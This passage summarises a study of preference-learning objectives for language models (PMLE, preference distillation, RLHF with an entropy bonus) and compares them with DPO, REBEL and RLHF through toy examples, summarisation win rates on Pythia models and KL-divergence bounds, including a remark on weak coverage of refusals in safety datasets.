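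The entropy bonus addresses a problem with ordinary RLHF. With plenty of data, a developer should rely less on the reference model and reduce $\beta$, but as $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy gives only the highest-reward answer. Suppose the ideal model gives a refusal, a neutral reply and harmful instructions with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the reference model gives them with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Even with a perfect reward model, RLHF produces 98% refusals at $\beta = \gamma/4$ and moves further from the ideal model as $\beta$ falls. With the entropy bonus, the best policy at $\beta = 0$ is exactly the ideal model.

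The assumption about people is hard to accept for long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.5 under the ideal model, a 100-token answer is $2^{100}$ times as likely as a 200-token one. Even with $\gamma = 0.1$, people would have to prefer the shorter answer by about 1,000 to 1. Dividing by the reference model, as DPO does, removes much of this effect because longer answers are less likely under both models. The researchers respond to the general worry that their assumption is too strong by arguing that existing methods rely on similar unstated assumptions.

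PMLE nevertheless did well in practice. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged model-written summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones, averaged over three training runs.

| Existing method | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B | New counterpart | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3% | 55.6% | PMLE | 49.1% | 59.0% |
| REBEL | 71.0% | 82.5% | Preference distillation | 73.8% | 83.9% |
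| RLHF | 72.0% | 82.0% | RLHF with entropy bonus | 73.0% | 84.0% |

REBEL trains a policy to match differences between a reward model's scores. Each new method improved on its counterpart by 1 to 3.4 percentage points. Using a reward model mattered much more, as the gap between DPO and either REBEL or RLHF was over 20 points. PMLE's KL divergence from the reference model was also less than half of DPO's. On Llama 3 8B, PMLE raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 44.7% to 53.2%, but the two methods scored almost the same on MT-Bench.

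The researchers prove that for all three objectives, the KL divergence from the ideal model to the policy falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Their upper bound on this divergence is smaller for the objective with the entropy bonus, which they offer as a theoretical explanation for why RLHF usually beats DPO. This is suggestive, but a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the actual error is smaller.

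All three bounds also include a coverage coefficient, which grows when the answers in the dataset differ from those the ideal model would give. If refusals make up 70% of the ideal model's answers to dangerous requests but only 1% of the answers that people compared, the coefficient can be about 70, and the bound then requires up to 70 times as many comparisons as it would with perfect coverage. This is a serious problem for safety datasets in which both answers in a pair are often harmful, because ranking one set of weapon instructions below another, even many thousands of times, can provide little evidence about how the model should refuse.
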